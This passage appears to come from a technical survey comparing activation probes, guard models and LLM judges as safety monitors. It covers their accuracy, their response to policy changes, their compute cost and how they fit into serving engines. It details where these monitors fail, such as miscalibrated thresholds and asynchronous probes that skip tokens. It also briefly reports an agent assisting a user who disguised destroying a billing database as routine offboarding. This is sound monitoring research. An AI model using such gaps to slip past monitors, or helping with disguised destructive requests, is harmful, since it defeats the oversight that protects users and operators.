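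Retraining helped more on larger hosts. New probes stayed at chance on Llama-3.2-1B, but the AUROC rose to 0.616 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.670 on Qwen3-8B, where the best probe had a hidden layer. Larger models may do more of the comparison in a single pass, and the benchmark's 800 combinations are not many for a probe to learn from, so the failure may not extend to a probe on a much larger host. Sadhu and colleagues also tried to make their probe depend on the rule, by building its direction from examples in which only the rule varied and removing the part that overlapped with refusal. That probe scored 0.605, and in 19 of the 20 areas it scored below random directions given the same layer search.

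The judge in the last two rows is Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards. It did no better than the probes when it had to give a verdict in one token, but it solved most of the templates when it could write out its reasoning first. This shows that the benchmark is solvable, but the researchers ran the reasoning version on only 40 of the 200 templates, with one prompt and one random seed. The 95% interval for getting all four right runs from 59% to 85%. The reasoning judge also used far more computation than the one-token judge, and nobody tested a fast detector with an equal amount, so it is still unclear whether reasoning is the only way to solve the task.

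### Do judges follow a changed policy?

A judge that receives the policy in its prompt seems well suited to policies that change. Two studies from 2026 tested this directly and got different results.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges records of AI agents' behaviour with either a strict or a lenient version of a safety policy. Four inexpensive judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts between the two versions, and nearly every change was from "unsafe" under the strict policy to "safe" under the lenient one, as expected. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed 59%, all in the expected direction. These judges clearly respond to the policy, but the direction of the changes doesn't show whether the right verdicts changed.

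The same judges also changed some verdicts when the researchers reworded the policy or moved its exceptions to the front, even though three annotators confirmed that the meaning was unchanged. Judges sometimes contradict themselves on an identical prompt, so the researchers subtracted that background rate from the figures given here. For three of the four inexpensive judges, the rewrites changed 3.5% to 7.6% of verdicts. The largest effect from one type of rewrite was on Gemini 3 Flash, where changing only the sentence structure changed 10.4% of verdicts. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on the other two, changing 9.1% of verdicts for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 6.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

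In the paper's own figures, real changes had an effect several times larger than cosmetic ones, which doesn't support its conclusion that judges react to both with comparable strength. The paper also reports that 18% to 43% of all changed verdicts came from clear cases under equivalent rewrites, without subtracting the rate at which verdicts change when the same prompt is rerun. The share was 31% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though rewriting the policy changed no more of its verdicts than a rerun did, so ordinary inconsistency could explain those changes.

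In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found judges much less responsive to policy changes. They tested 13 models with two altered safety policies. One classified every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe, and the other classified any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a neutral one. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the correct verdict changed for over 15% of prompts, but the judges changed only about 5% of their verdicts. Under the original policy, they were about as accurate without the policy text as with it. A judge can therefore appear to follow a policy when the policy matches the verdicts it would give anyway.

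Two further experiments suggest why. The judges adapted to the altered definitions more than twice as well when they were asked to answer "class 1" or "class 2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe". When a policy made ball sports the only forbidden topic, most judges followed it almost perfectly. The exceptions included the Claude models and the small model Tiny Aya, which got 15% to 45% of cases wrong when the prompt was dangerous but unrelated to sport. So most of these judges can apply an unfamiliar rule, but they have trouble setting aside what they learned in safety training.

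This may also explain why the studies disagree. Weng and colleagues made one policy more or less strict without reversing what counts as dangerous, and they deliberately included many borderline cases. Alloula and colleagues reversed judgements that developers train into their models. Ordinary business rules resemble the ball-sports policy more than the self-harm one. Safety training is unlikely to favor a 90-day retention limit over a 500-day one, so it should interfere less with such rules. The judge still has to work out the answer, and a one-token verdict wasn't enough for that on the crossed benchmark.

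The question in the prompt also matters. Sadhu and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter judge on several benchmarks, always asking whether the request was harmful or unsafe. It did well on harmful prompts but scored 0.179, far below chance, on documents about compliance with AI regulation. A judge for the retention policy should be asked whether the company met the deadline.

### When the policy changes

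A fixed-policy probe is adequate when one stable policy covers all the traffic and the labels follow that policy. The training and test sets should include cases just under and just over each limit, such as data kept for 85 and 95 days, and cases that sound bad but comply. The probe should also outperform a classifier that uses only the words. If an alarm only sends the case to a person or a judge, a probe that detects what generally sounds like a violation may be enough, provided it rarely misses violations that sound harmless.

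A company that rewords its policy without changing what it allows doesn't need to update a probe if the policy isn't in the host model's prompt. The new wording can't affect that probe's output, unlike the judges in which Weng and colleagues found wording effects. If the policy is in the prompt, as in *PVDetector* or prompted probing, the new wording changes the activations, so the probe needs to be tested again.

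If the company changes what the policy allows, somebody has to relabel the affected examples. Moving the retention limit from 90 to 500 days reverses the verdict only for cases between those limits. The engineers can correct those labels and refit the probe, reusing the stored activations if the policy wasn't in the host's prompt. They also need enough cases on both sides of 500 days, which the old dataset may not contain. Until they refit the probe, it will still flag data that the company is now allowed to keep.

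Relabelling becomes impractical when the rules change every week or each customer has a different contract. A judge that reasons about the supplied policy is then the better choice, and a probe might select which cases to send to it. For a plain numerical limit, ordinary software can compare the dates in the company's records more reliably than a judge or a probe. *GAVEL* similarly divides the work of classifying activations. Separate detectors detect small elements, such as making a threat or processing a payment, and written rules combine them. An operator could then change the rules without retraining the detectors, unless a new rule needs a new element.

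A company can test whichever system it uses with a small crossed set of its own. The online shop could write two refund rules, one allowing 30 days for electronics and 60 for clothing, and the other the reverse. It could then pair each rule with two refund requests made after 45 days, one for headphones and one for a coat. If the system gives the headphones the same verdict under both rules, the shop can't rely on it to apply a new refund policy from its text alone.

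## How accurate are probes beside guard models and generative judges?

Many services have one stable definition of a violation and don't need a detector that can apply a new policy from its text. They mainly need to know which kind of detector makes the fewest mistakes. Published comparisons disagree widely. In one, a probe scores nearly twice as high as a judge built on the same model, while in another, a judge catches clearly more violations than the best probe. The studies used different tasks and models, but much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers set up the comparisons.

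### Setting equal terms

A fair comparison runs every detector on the same texts, sets every threshold for the same false-positive rate on the same validation data, and gives every detector the same labelled examples to learn from. Researchers seldom meet the last condition. They usually train the probe on examples from the same source as the test data but use the guard model or judge without further training. It therefore matters whether a judge was only prompted or also fine-tuned on those examples.

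Thresholds alone can produce a very large gap in measured accuracy between detectors. Suppose a guard model gives a case of late data deletion a 3% chance of being unsafe and a case of timely deletion 0.5%. It ranks the two correctly, but with a threshold of 50% it flags neither. Sadhu and colleagues found this pattern when they ran guard models for harmful content on OmniCompliance, their main regulatory benchmark. They then used labelled compliance cases to set a new threshold for each detector, without changing any weights.

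In the table below, the first F1 column uses each detector's usual threshold, which for the probe already comes from compliance data. The second uses a threshold fitted to ten pairs of cases, and the third uses one fitted to all the calibration data. The last column gives the share of compliant cases that each detector flags when it catches 95% of violations.

| Detector | AUROC | F1, usual threshold | F1, ten pairs | F1, all data | False positives at 95% recall |
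|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe on Llama-3.2-1B | 0.952 | 0.897 | 0.871 | 0.895 | 12% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.908 | 0.158 | 0.766 | 0.804 | 40% |
| Prompted judge (8B) | 0.901 | 0.831 | 0.748 | 0.817 | 33% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.875 | 0.124 | 0.691 | 0.715 | 59% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.749 | 0.265 | 0.542 | 0.580 | 77% |

Qwen3Guard's F1 rises from 0.158 to 0.804 after recalibration, so its low initial score was mostly due to its threshold. The probe stays near 0.90, and the remaining gap reflects its better ranking. These scores should be compared with a baseline of 0.667, which a detector would get by flagging everything, because half of the test cases are violations. Llama Guard 3 scores below that baseline even after recalibration. Recalibrating the judge with ten pairs lowered its F1 from 0.831 to 0.748, evidently because ten pairs were too few to improve on its default threshold.

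A guard model's accuracy also depends on whether a compliance case is formatted as a user's request or as a model's reply. WildGuard's AUROC on OmniCompliance was 0.785 with the request format and 0.875 with the reply format. On a set of medical cases, it rose from 0.599 with the request format to 0.967 with the reply format. The table lists each guard's score with its better format.

Even with equal thresholds, the comparison is uneven because the probe was trained on compliance cases and the guards on harmful content. A word-count classifier trained on the same compliance cases reached an AUROC of 0.896 and an F1 of 0.822, about as good as the recalibrated judge and Qwen3Guard. Much of the probe's lead may therefore come from its training labels rather than from the activations.

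The comparison is fairer when the probe has not been trained on cases from the test benchmark. Sadhu and colleagues trained a probe without any OmniCompliance cases, and it scored 0.783 on a smaller sample from that benchmark. This is well below the 0.908 for Qwen3Guard and 0.901 for the judge, although both are about eight times the size of the model the probe runs on. A company with no labelled examples of its own would have done better with either of these larger models.

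### Harmful content, where guard models are at home

On harmful prompts the order is clearer. Sadhu and colleagues trained a probe on seven safety datasets and tested it on three others, along with the guards. The figures are AUROCs:

| Detector | WildJailbreak | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe on Llama-3.2-1B | 0.767 | 0.931 | 0.649 |
| WildGuard | 0.972 | 0.990 | 0.966 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.945 | 0.973 | 0.942 |
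| Prompted judge (8B) | 0.864 | 0.843 | 0.785 |

WildGuard and Qwen3Guard both beat the probe on all three datasets, by as much as 0.32. The comparison favours the guards because they are larger and were trained on more data, about 87,000 examples for WildGuard and roughly a million for Qwen3Guard. But this prior training is also a practical advantage, since a team that only wants to catch harmful requests can use a guard model as it is, without collecting its own labels.

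How often the guards flag harmless prompts depends heavily on the kind of prompt. WildGuard flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, such as questions about how to kill a computer process, while a probe calibrated for compliance flagged 44%. On OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, WildGuard flagged 75%, Qwen3Guard 57% and the same probe 33%.

*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for probes. Its detector, SIREN, uses linear probes to find neurons that respond to unsafe content, then combines neurons from many layers with learned weights. The paper reports that SIREN substantially outperforms open guard models on several benchmarks while training 250 times fewer parameters.

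Sadhu and colleagues retested SIREN on seven safety benchmarks, and it ranked less favourably. Its macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes) was 72.3, compared with 84.4 for Qwen3Guard and 79.3 for WildGuard. SIREN scored higher than the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 (34.9) but lower than a word count (74.6). The retest used Llama-3.2-1B as the host and each detector's usual threshold. SIREN flagged 41% of a set of ordinary instructions, so its threshold was probably too low for these texts. A larger host or a new threshold might improve its ranking.

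### Rivals trained on the same examples

Cunningham and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal labels by training probes and full classifiers on the same 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about biological weapons. The host was the largest of a family of Claude 3 Sonnet models. The rival classifiers were smaller members of that family that took about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute to run. The harmful test prompts included 2,500 that people had used to break an earlier system.

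The two better probes fell between the 2% and 9% classifiers in accuracy. One smoothed token scores with an exponential moving average, and the other read the last token of an added question about biological weapons. A third probe, trained like the first but applied to the average of all the tokens, did worse than the smallest classifier. So on equal labels, a well-designed linear probe was about as accurate as a small fine-tuned model and less accurate than a large one.

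Fine-tuning a copy of the host's last layer did much better. It matched or slightly exceeded the 25% classifier, and fine-tuning 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers didn't clearly help further. The retrained layer had a higher validation loss than full classifiers with the same test performance, so its advantage appeared mainly on unfamiliar prompts. The host's earlier layers evidently provided much useful information that a weighted sum couldn't extract. Cunningham and colleagues note that longer training might have improved the small classifiers, which would make the probes look somewhat worse by comparison.

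McKenzie and colleagues compared probes on Llama-3.3-70B with fine-tuned and prompted language models. They trained the probes and the fine-tuned models on the same synthetic high- and low-stakes conversations, and gave the prompted models no training examples. The six test sets included medical notes, mental-health posts and requests to an assistant with tools. GPT-4o labelled the test conversations, and the researchers discarded those it marked as ambiguous, which made the task easier for every detector.

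The probes had a higher mean AUROC than every 1-billion-parameter model, both versions of Gemma-12B and the prompted Llama-8B, but a lower one than the fine-tuned Llama-8B and the prompted Gemma-27B and Llama-70B. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe had 43% recall, compared with 55% for the best language model, and the prompted Llama-8B also beat the probes. Ranking the detectors by AUROC alone would have missed this reversal, which matters in deployment.

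The probes were weaker partly because they lacked realistic training data. Adding only 32 labelled examples from the same sources as the test sets improved them, and adding more raised their mean AUROC above that of the prompted Llama-70B. This part of the comparison is uneven because the prompted model did not get those examples. It is still realistic, because a team can add a few dozen labelled examples to a probe's training set much more easily than it can fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter judge.

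### Rivals taken off the shelf

Oldfield and colleagues compared their probes on Gemma-3-27B with three prompted models and two guards. The task was to recognise harmful prompts in WildGuardMix.

| Detector | F1 |
|---|---:|
| Polynomial probe | 88.5 |
| Linear probe | 86.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 86.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, prompted | 83.2 |
| o3-mini, prompted | 82.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 76.9 |
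| ShieldGemma (2B), best threshold | 69.9 |

The linear probe beats GPT-4o-mini by only 0.2 points, even though it was trained on about 69,000 labelled WildGuardMix prompts. The judges had to apply "a standard LLM safety policy", which may not match the criteria WildGuardMix's labellers used. Oldfield and colleagues point out that they did not fine-tune the rival models and did little work on the prompt. The judges are also old by current standards. When the same linear probe was tested on ToxicChat, whose labellers tolerate more, its F1 fell to 46, which suggests that it had closely learned where WildGuardMix's labellers drew the line.

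The comparison also leaves out the most obvious guard model to include, WildGuard, which its developers trained for this kind of data. On the WildGuard benchmark, Sadhu and colleagues measured a macro F1 of 89.9 for WildGuard and 90.0 for Qwen3Guard. Macro F1 differs from the F1 in the table, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a good guard model performs at least as well as the best of these probes.

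A commercial project produced a much larger gap. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes detectors for personal data in English and Japanese messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. The detectors had to mark names, addresses, telephone numbers and email addresses so that Rakuten could remove them before further processing. Goodfire used Llama 3.1 8B only to produce activations from the messages. It passed these activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a few active features out of many thousands, and trained a classifier on those features.

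The resulting probe reached an F1 of 96%, while the same Llama model reached 51% when Goodfire prompted it as a judge. Much larger judges, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1, performed about as well as the probe. The small judge may have noticed more personal data than its score suggests, because it had to write down what it found, and a small model can recognise an address yet omit part of it or put it in the wrong format.

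The probe's advantage disappeared against a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, which is considerably smaller than Llama 3.1 8B. Both found the same number of items with exactly the right boundaries, and DeBERTa found more when matching half of an item's words was enough. Rakuten still chose the probe. Once the reader model is running, a team can add probes for other kinds of data without changing the existing ones, whereas a fine-tuned model needs more training, which may disrupt what it already does.

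### Finding harm inside long agent sessions

The Iris Cyber Probe gives the best recent result for probes. Alfano and colleagues compared it with three language models as judges, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 6,282 conversations between users and agents, which contained 25,004 harmful chunks and 91,585 harmless ones. Each judge scored one chunk at a time for harmfulness from 0 to 100, given the preceding conversation and a detailed cyber policy. The researchers set every detector's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations.

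| Detector | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.6% | 5.1% | 90.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0% | 3.5% | 85.8% | 4.8% |

The probe caught about 5,100 more harmful chunks than Kimi K3, but it also flagged about 3,300 more harmless ones. The 5% setting equalises false alarms per conversation, not per chunk, so the headline figures of 93.1% and 72.7% overstate the difference somewhat. A stricter setting, meant to flag 1% of harmless conversations, allows a better comparison because the probe and GLM-5.3 Flash happened to flag almost the same share of harmless chunks, 1.59% and 1.57%. The probe still located harm better at that setting, catching 65.0% of the harmful chunks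 while GLM caught 36.8%.

Most of this advantage is in detecting harmful assistance from the agent rather than harmful requests from the user. At the 5% setting, the probe caught 94.7% of harmful requests, compared with 84.9% for Kimi K3, and 92.4% of harmful assistance, compared with 67.5%. In one example, a user described destroying a billing database as routine offboarding work. Kimi K3 scored the agent's assistance at 50, below its threshold of 73.

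For whole conversations, Kimi K3 came within 1.5 percentage points of the probe. A harmful conversation usually contains several harmful chunks, and a judge has to catch only one to flag the conversation. A service that closes the session or calls a reviewer at the first alarm would gain little accuracy from the probe.

The probe also had an advantage over the judges because it was trained on about a million labelled chunks, while they had only a prompt. The labelling workflow described earlier produced both the training and test labels, so the probe could learn that workflow's particular boundary, including its mistakes. Each judge made a single call at a low reasoning setting. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that the probe can beat a single call without being better than the workflow that labelled its training data. The judges had an advantage too, since they received each chunk complete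 and already marked, whereas the probe scored tokens as they arrived.

The ranking changes outside the agent sessions. On 1,000 isolated requests about attack techniques and 750 harmless security questions, the probe had the highest full AUROC, 0.962. When AUROC was restricted to false-positive rates up to 10%, all three judges did better, scoring 0.877 to 0.893 compared with 0.867 for the probe. With the thresholds from the earlier 5% setting, the probe caught 78.7% of the harmful requests and the judges 74.8% to 76.7%, but the probe also flagged 5.7% of the harmless questions, compared with 2.3% to 3.3% for the judges.

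The judges also raised fewer false alarms on 3,217 harmless coding sessions. The probe flagged 18 sessions, DeepSeek three, Kimi K3 one and GLM none. Here the judges read whole sessions with separately chosen thresholds, while the probe could raise an alarm at any of up to a million tokens, so the two did not perform quite the same task. The probe's rate, 0.56%, was still far below the 5% its threshold allowed on the harder validation conversations. (Its results on replayed attacks belong to a later section.)

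### Why activations can beat the model's own answer

Why does the model in the Rakuten result do so badly when asked directly, if its activations contain enough information for a 96% F1?

Consider a judge that must answer "yes" or "no" with one token. The model compares its final activation $h$, after a last normalisation step, with a fixed vector $u$ for each token in its vocabulary. Leaving out small constants that some models add, the odds of the two answers are

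$$\log\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{no})} = (u_{\text{yes}}-u_{\text{no}})\cdot h$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the activation's components, like a linear probe, but the judge's weights come from the model's general training, while a probe's are learned from labelled examples of the task. A probe on the same activation could use the judge's weights if they were best, and with enough suitable labels it will often find better ones.

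Suppose the first coordinate of $h$ records how alarming a reply sounds and the second records whether it breaks the shop's refund policy. Two violating replies lie at (0, 2) and (2, 2), and two acceptable ones at (1, 0) and (3, 0). If the judge's answer direction is (1, 1), the violating replies score 2 and 4 and the acceptable ones 1 and 3. One of the four pairs of a violating and an acceptable reply is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A probe with the direction (0, 1) scores both violating replies 2 and both acceptable ones 0, so its AUROC is 1. Moving the judge's threshold couldn't raise its AUROC, because a threshold doesn't change the order of the scores.

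A probe can also read an earlier layer, where the distinction may be easier to extract than it is just before the model writes a token. Its scores are finer than those of judges that write whole numbers. When many texts share a score, a threshold must flag all of them or none. At the 1% setting in Alfano and colleagues' study, Kimi K3's thresholds flagged 23 of the 3,846 harmless validation conversations, while the probe's flagged 38, so part of the judge's false-positive allowance went unused.

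Sadhu and colleagues compared a probe with its host model's answers on OmniCompliance. They sampled five verdicts from the host for each case and used the probe to choose among them. With Llama-3.2-1B, a random choice was right 54% of the time, a choice based on the host's odds for the two verdicts was right 70% of the time, and the probe's choice was right 87% of the time. With Llama-3.1-8B, the unaided answer was right 78% of the time and the probe's choice 89%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the probe raised accuracy only from 84% to 86%, but it had little room to help because the right verdict was among the five samples in just 87% of cases. The earlier results for whitening on DynaGuard's activations and for probes on GPT-4o are consistent with these.

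A model's answer can still be more accurate than a probe on its activations. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, a prompted Llama-70B, the same size as the model the probes read, ranked conversations better than probes trained only on synthetic data. The synthetic labels came from a different source than the test data, so the probes learned a slightly wrong direction. The model's answer uses a fixed direction that doesn't depend on a small or unrepresentative training set.

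The probe was trained on labels and the model's answer had no such help, so the gap also doesn't show that the model "knows" something it can't express. Fine-tuning a model to answer gives it the same help, and the results with DeBERTa and with Cunningham and colleagues' retrained layer suggest that this can remove or reverse the gap. A judge that reasons before answering can work out a comparison that isn't yet in the activations, as it did on the crossed rules in the previous section.

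### The same question on a quantized host

None of the studies discussed here compares a probe on a quantized model with the same quantized model's written verdict, the comparison that matters most to a team with such a model. The closest same-model comparison is Sadhu and colleagues' test with Llama-3.2-1B and larger hosts, all at 16 bits. They also ran probes on 8-bit versions of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, but compared those probes only with word counts. Goodfire doesn't state the precision of its Llama model. Alfano and colleagues served Beam with 4-bit NVFP4 weights in their speed tests, but they don't clearly state its precision when they measured the probe's accuracy, and their judges were other models.

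The separate measurements described earlier give only a rough idea of what to expect. Quantization reduced the AUROC of Duan's frozen probes very little, and it usually lowered the accuracy of answers in Singh and Sajjad's tests by a few points. The host models, tasks and measures differ, so subtracting one loss from the other would be meaningless.

Quantization also may not hurt a one-token answer much more than a probe. Both depend on the activation along a single direction, and Chen and colleagues found that rounding error mostly misses the directions the model uses to choose its next token. Some of the accuracy a one-token answer does lose could come from a shift towards "yes" or "no", which a new threshold would correct. Quantization is more likely to harm a judge that writes out its reasoning, since one changed token can lead to a different argument. A well-trained probe will most likely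 keep whatever lead it had at 16 bits, though this is a prediction.

A team can compare a probe with the quantized host's own verdicts using only one pass per text. If the prompt ends with the policy question, that pass yields both the activation at the last token and the odds of the two verdicts. The engineers fit the probe on one part of the labelled texts, set a threshold for each method on a second part, and compare recall at the same false-positive rate on a third. They should also fine-tune a copy of the host's last layer on the first part, so that the host and the probe have equal access to labels. Running the same test at 16 bits would show whether quantization changes the difference in recall.

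The table below lists the main comparisons. Models marked "prompted" were not trained on the task, and guard models marked "off the shelf" were trained by their developers on other data.

| Test and source | Probe's host | Rival | Measure | Probe | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Regulatory cases, Sadhu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, 16-bit | Qwen3Guard, recalibrated | F1 | 0.895 | 0.804 |
| The same, without regulatory cases from that benchmark in training | Llama-3.2-1B, 16-bit | Qwen3Guard, off the shelf | AUROC | 0.783 | 0.908 |
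| JailbreakBench, Sadhu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, 16-bit | WildGuard, off the shelf | AUROC | 0.649 | 0.966 |
| Seven safety benchmarks, SIREN of Jiao and colleagues as retested | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3Guard, off the shelf | Macro F1 | 72.3 | 84.4 |
| High-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Best language-model classifier | Recall at 1% false positives | 43% | 55% |
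| Biological weapons, Cunningham and colleagues | Largest Claude 3 Sonnet model | Classifiers fine-tuned on the same data, at 2% and 9% of the host's cost | Log-scale AUROC | Between the two | – |
| WildGuardMix, Oldfield and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B | GPT-4o-mini, prompted | F1 | 86.9–88.5 | 86.6 |
| Personal data, Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B | The same model, prompted | F1 | 96% | 51% |
| Cyber misuse by chunk, Alfano and colleagues | Beam | Kimi K3, prompted | Recall at the 5% setting | 93.1% | 72.7% |
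| The same, by conversation | Beam | Kimi K3, prompted | Recall at the 5% setting | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Isolated cyber requests | Beam | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, prompted | AUROC up to 10% false positives | 0.867 | 0.893 |
| Harmless coding sessions | Beam | Kimi K3, prompted | Sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

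## What does a probe save, and how are probes and judges combined?

A judge that catches a few more violations than a probe may still cost too much to run on every reply. How much a probe saves depends on whether its host model would be running anyway. On live traffic, a probe can also select the few cases that a judge then checks.

### Operations for 1,000 tokens

A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads, a multiplication and an addition. A judge with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.6 × 10¹³ operations to read 1,000 tokens. A linear probe that scores every token needs two operations for each of the 4,096 entries in an activation, or about 8 × 10⁶ for the same text:

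$$\frac{2\times 8\times 10^{9}\times 1{,}000}{2\times 4{,}096\times 1{,}000}\approx 2\times 10^{6}$$

So the probe needs about two million times fewer operations. This agrees with the six orders of magnitude that McKenzie and colleagues report. Their favoured probe has two weight vectors of 8,192 entries each, so it needs about 33,000 operations per token. That is 490,000 times fewer than an 8-billion-parameter judge needs and 4.3 million times fewer than a 70-billion-parameter one. Their estimate excludes the computation used for training.

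Larger probes still need very little computation. The Iris Cyber Probe has about 350,000 weights, so it needs roughly 700,000 operations per token, about 23,000 times fewer than the 8-billion-parameter judge. Using a small neural probe instead of a linear one therefore hardly changes the total operation count, although it can affect delay.

The gap between probe and judge grows with session length. If a judge checks a 20,000-token session after every 1,000 tokens and reads everything so far each time, it reads 210,000 tokens in total, while the probe scores each of the 20,000 tokens once. Serving software can reuse much of the judge's earlier computation. Alfano and colleagues assumed 85% reuse when they estimated the cost of their judges, which would reduce the total here to about 31,500 tokens.

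### When the host runs only to classify

To audit emails written by its human staff, the shop has to run a host model just for the probe. The probe's own 8 million operations add very little to the host's computation.

An 8-billion-parameter host that stops at layer 16 of 32, where the probe is, needs about 8 × 10¹² operations for 1,000 tokens, half of what a judge of the same size needs to read them. Writing the verdict adds almost nothing to the judge's total if it is a single word, and about 3 × 10¹² operations if it is a 200-token explanation. The saving is therefore a factor of 2 to 2.4, down from two million.

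| Detector | Operations for 1,000 tokens | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe on a host that is already running | 8 × 10⁶ | Under 0.1 MB | – |
| Guard model with 1 billion parameters, one-token verdict | 2 × 10¹² | 2 GB | 0.5 GB |
| Probe at layer 16 of an 8-billion-parameter host | 8 × 10¹² | 8 GB | 2 GB |
| Judge with 8 billion parameters, one-token verdict | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 16 GB | 4 GB |
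| The same judge, 200-token explanation | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 16 GB | 4 GB |

Quantization mainly speeds up writing, where fetching the weights takes most of the time, so it helps a judge that writes more than a probe that only reads. Reading is mostly limited by arithmetic, since the chip processes many tokens together. On a graphics card that performs 10¹⁴ operations and fetches 1,000 GB per second, the judge reads 1,000 tokens in 0.16 seconds, then writes 200 tokens in 3.2 seconds with 16-bit weights or 0.8 seconds with 4-bit weights. The half-depth host with a probe takes about 0.08 seconds to read the same text at either precision, since weight-only quantization usually leaves the arithmetic at 16 bits.

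In this example, the probe is 42 times faster than the judge at 16 bits and 12 times faster at 4 bits, so quantization narrows the speed gap between a stand-alone probe and a judge that writes an explanation. Processing many texts at once narrows it further, because one fetch of the weights then serves all of them. Formats that also round the activations, such as W8A8, can speed up reading the text too if the chip supports low-precision arithmetic.

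In *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) tested Layer Enhanced Classification, an early method of cutting down a host model for classification, on models with up to 8 billion parameters. They removed every layer above a chosen one and trained a linear classifier on the remaining activations. Cutting Llama Guard 3 8B after 12 of its 32 layers left 42% of its parameters. The classifier then reached an F1 of 0.96 on harmful prompts, compared with 0.94 at full depth and 0.71 for the guard's own verdicts. A classifier on Qwen2.5-0.5B reached 0.95 with 5 of the model's 24 layers, or 0.21 billion parameters.

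These scores probably overstate how much of the model can be cut. The safe and unsafe prompts came from two different datasets, so the classifier could have learned to tell the datasets apart. On a separate prompt-injection task, a single layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B was enough to reach an F1 of 0.96, which suggests that this test was easy too. Sawtell and colleagues also didn't quantize their models, citing earlier work in which similar classifiers kept most of their performance on quantized ones. Given Duan's results on frozen probes, a cut-down 4-bit host should work, but the chosen layer still needs testing on the shop's own emails.

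A small quantized guard model can need less compute and memory than a probe on a larger host. In the table, a guard with one billion parameters needs a quarter of the operations and a quarter of the memory of the 8-billion-parameter host run to half depth. If the shop only wants to catch harmful content, and such a guard is accurate enough, the probe saves neither compute nor memory. To enforce its refund policy, the shop would have to fine-tune the guard first. It could also attach a probe to a host of the guard's size, or to the guard itself, and run only the first half of the layers.

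The larger host compares better with guards as the shop adds policies, because each additional probe adds about 8 million operations, while each additional guard adds 2 × 10¹². With five policies, the half-depth host takes less computation than five separate guards, but more than a single guard trained on all five. *GateWatch* (2026) describes a system that shares even more work between probes. They use features from a sparse autoencoder, and the software computes each feature only once, however many probes need it.

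Adding a guard to a live chatbot can require far more memory than adding a probe. Meyoyan and Del Corro measured 6.5 to 7.0 GB for Llama-3.2-3B with their probes attached, compared with 22.8 GB when Llama Guard 3 screened the prompts first. The difference of about 16 GB is roughly what an 8-billion-parameter model takes at 16 bits. Storing the guard's weights at 4 bits would save about 12 GB, bringing the total to about 11 GB.

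### Reading activations in a serving engine

The delay a probe adds depends on how it fits into the software that serves the host model, so operation counts predict it poorly. The usual extension points in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving engines, give access to next-token scores but not to activations in the middle of the model, so a team has to add code inside the engine.

The main difficulty is batching. To use the graphics card efficiently, the engine processes tokens from many requests in one pass and changes which requests are included at every step. If one customer has just sent 300 tokens and the chatbot is writing replies to two others, the next pass processes a matrix with 302 rows. One step later, the engine may have finished a reply and started on a new customer, so the same row belongs to a different conversation. Code that loses track of which conversation each row belongs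 to would give one customer's score to another.

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that recalculates this mapping at every step in vLLM. The library also handles the way vLLM's version of Llama splits the residual stream. Each layer returns its latest feed-forward output separately from the rest of the stream, and the next layer adds them together. Code that captures only the feed-forward output gives the probe the wrong vector without raising an error. To check for such mistakes, Khatri ran the same tokens through vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, a library common in research, and required the captured activations to agree to within 0.1%.

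*Undercurrent* can run a probe in two ways. One is inline, as part of generation, so the engine waits for the probe's score and can stop the reply. The operator can set a time limit and choose whether the reply continues ("failing open") or stops ("failing closed") when the probe exceeds it. Failing open suits a probe that only collects statistics. Failing closed suits a probe that guards against serious harm, although a software fault can then interrupt harmless replies.

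An asynchronous probe scores queued copies of the activations while the host continues writing. It doesn't delay the reply, but in this library it can't stop one either, so its scores go to a log or a reviewer. The queue has a limited length, and the operator decides what happens when it fills up. Khatri tested two settings with an artificially slow probe that took about twice as long per token as the host. When the software discarded activations that didn't fit, the host kept its speed, but the probe scored only about half of the tokens. Making the host wait allowed the probe to score every token but reduced throughput by 53%. Skipping half of the tokens is a serious gap if a single sentence can break the policy, because the probe could miss that sentence.

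Inline probes have drawbacks in vLLM too. The engine plans a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests, so it produces at least one more token after a probe raises an alarm. One slow probe delays every conversation in the batch. The host also runs more slowly, because the library requires turning off the engine's usual speed-up (replaying a recorded sequence of operations), which skips the code that captures activations.

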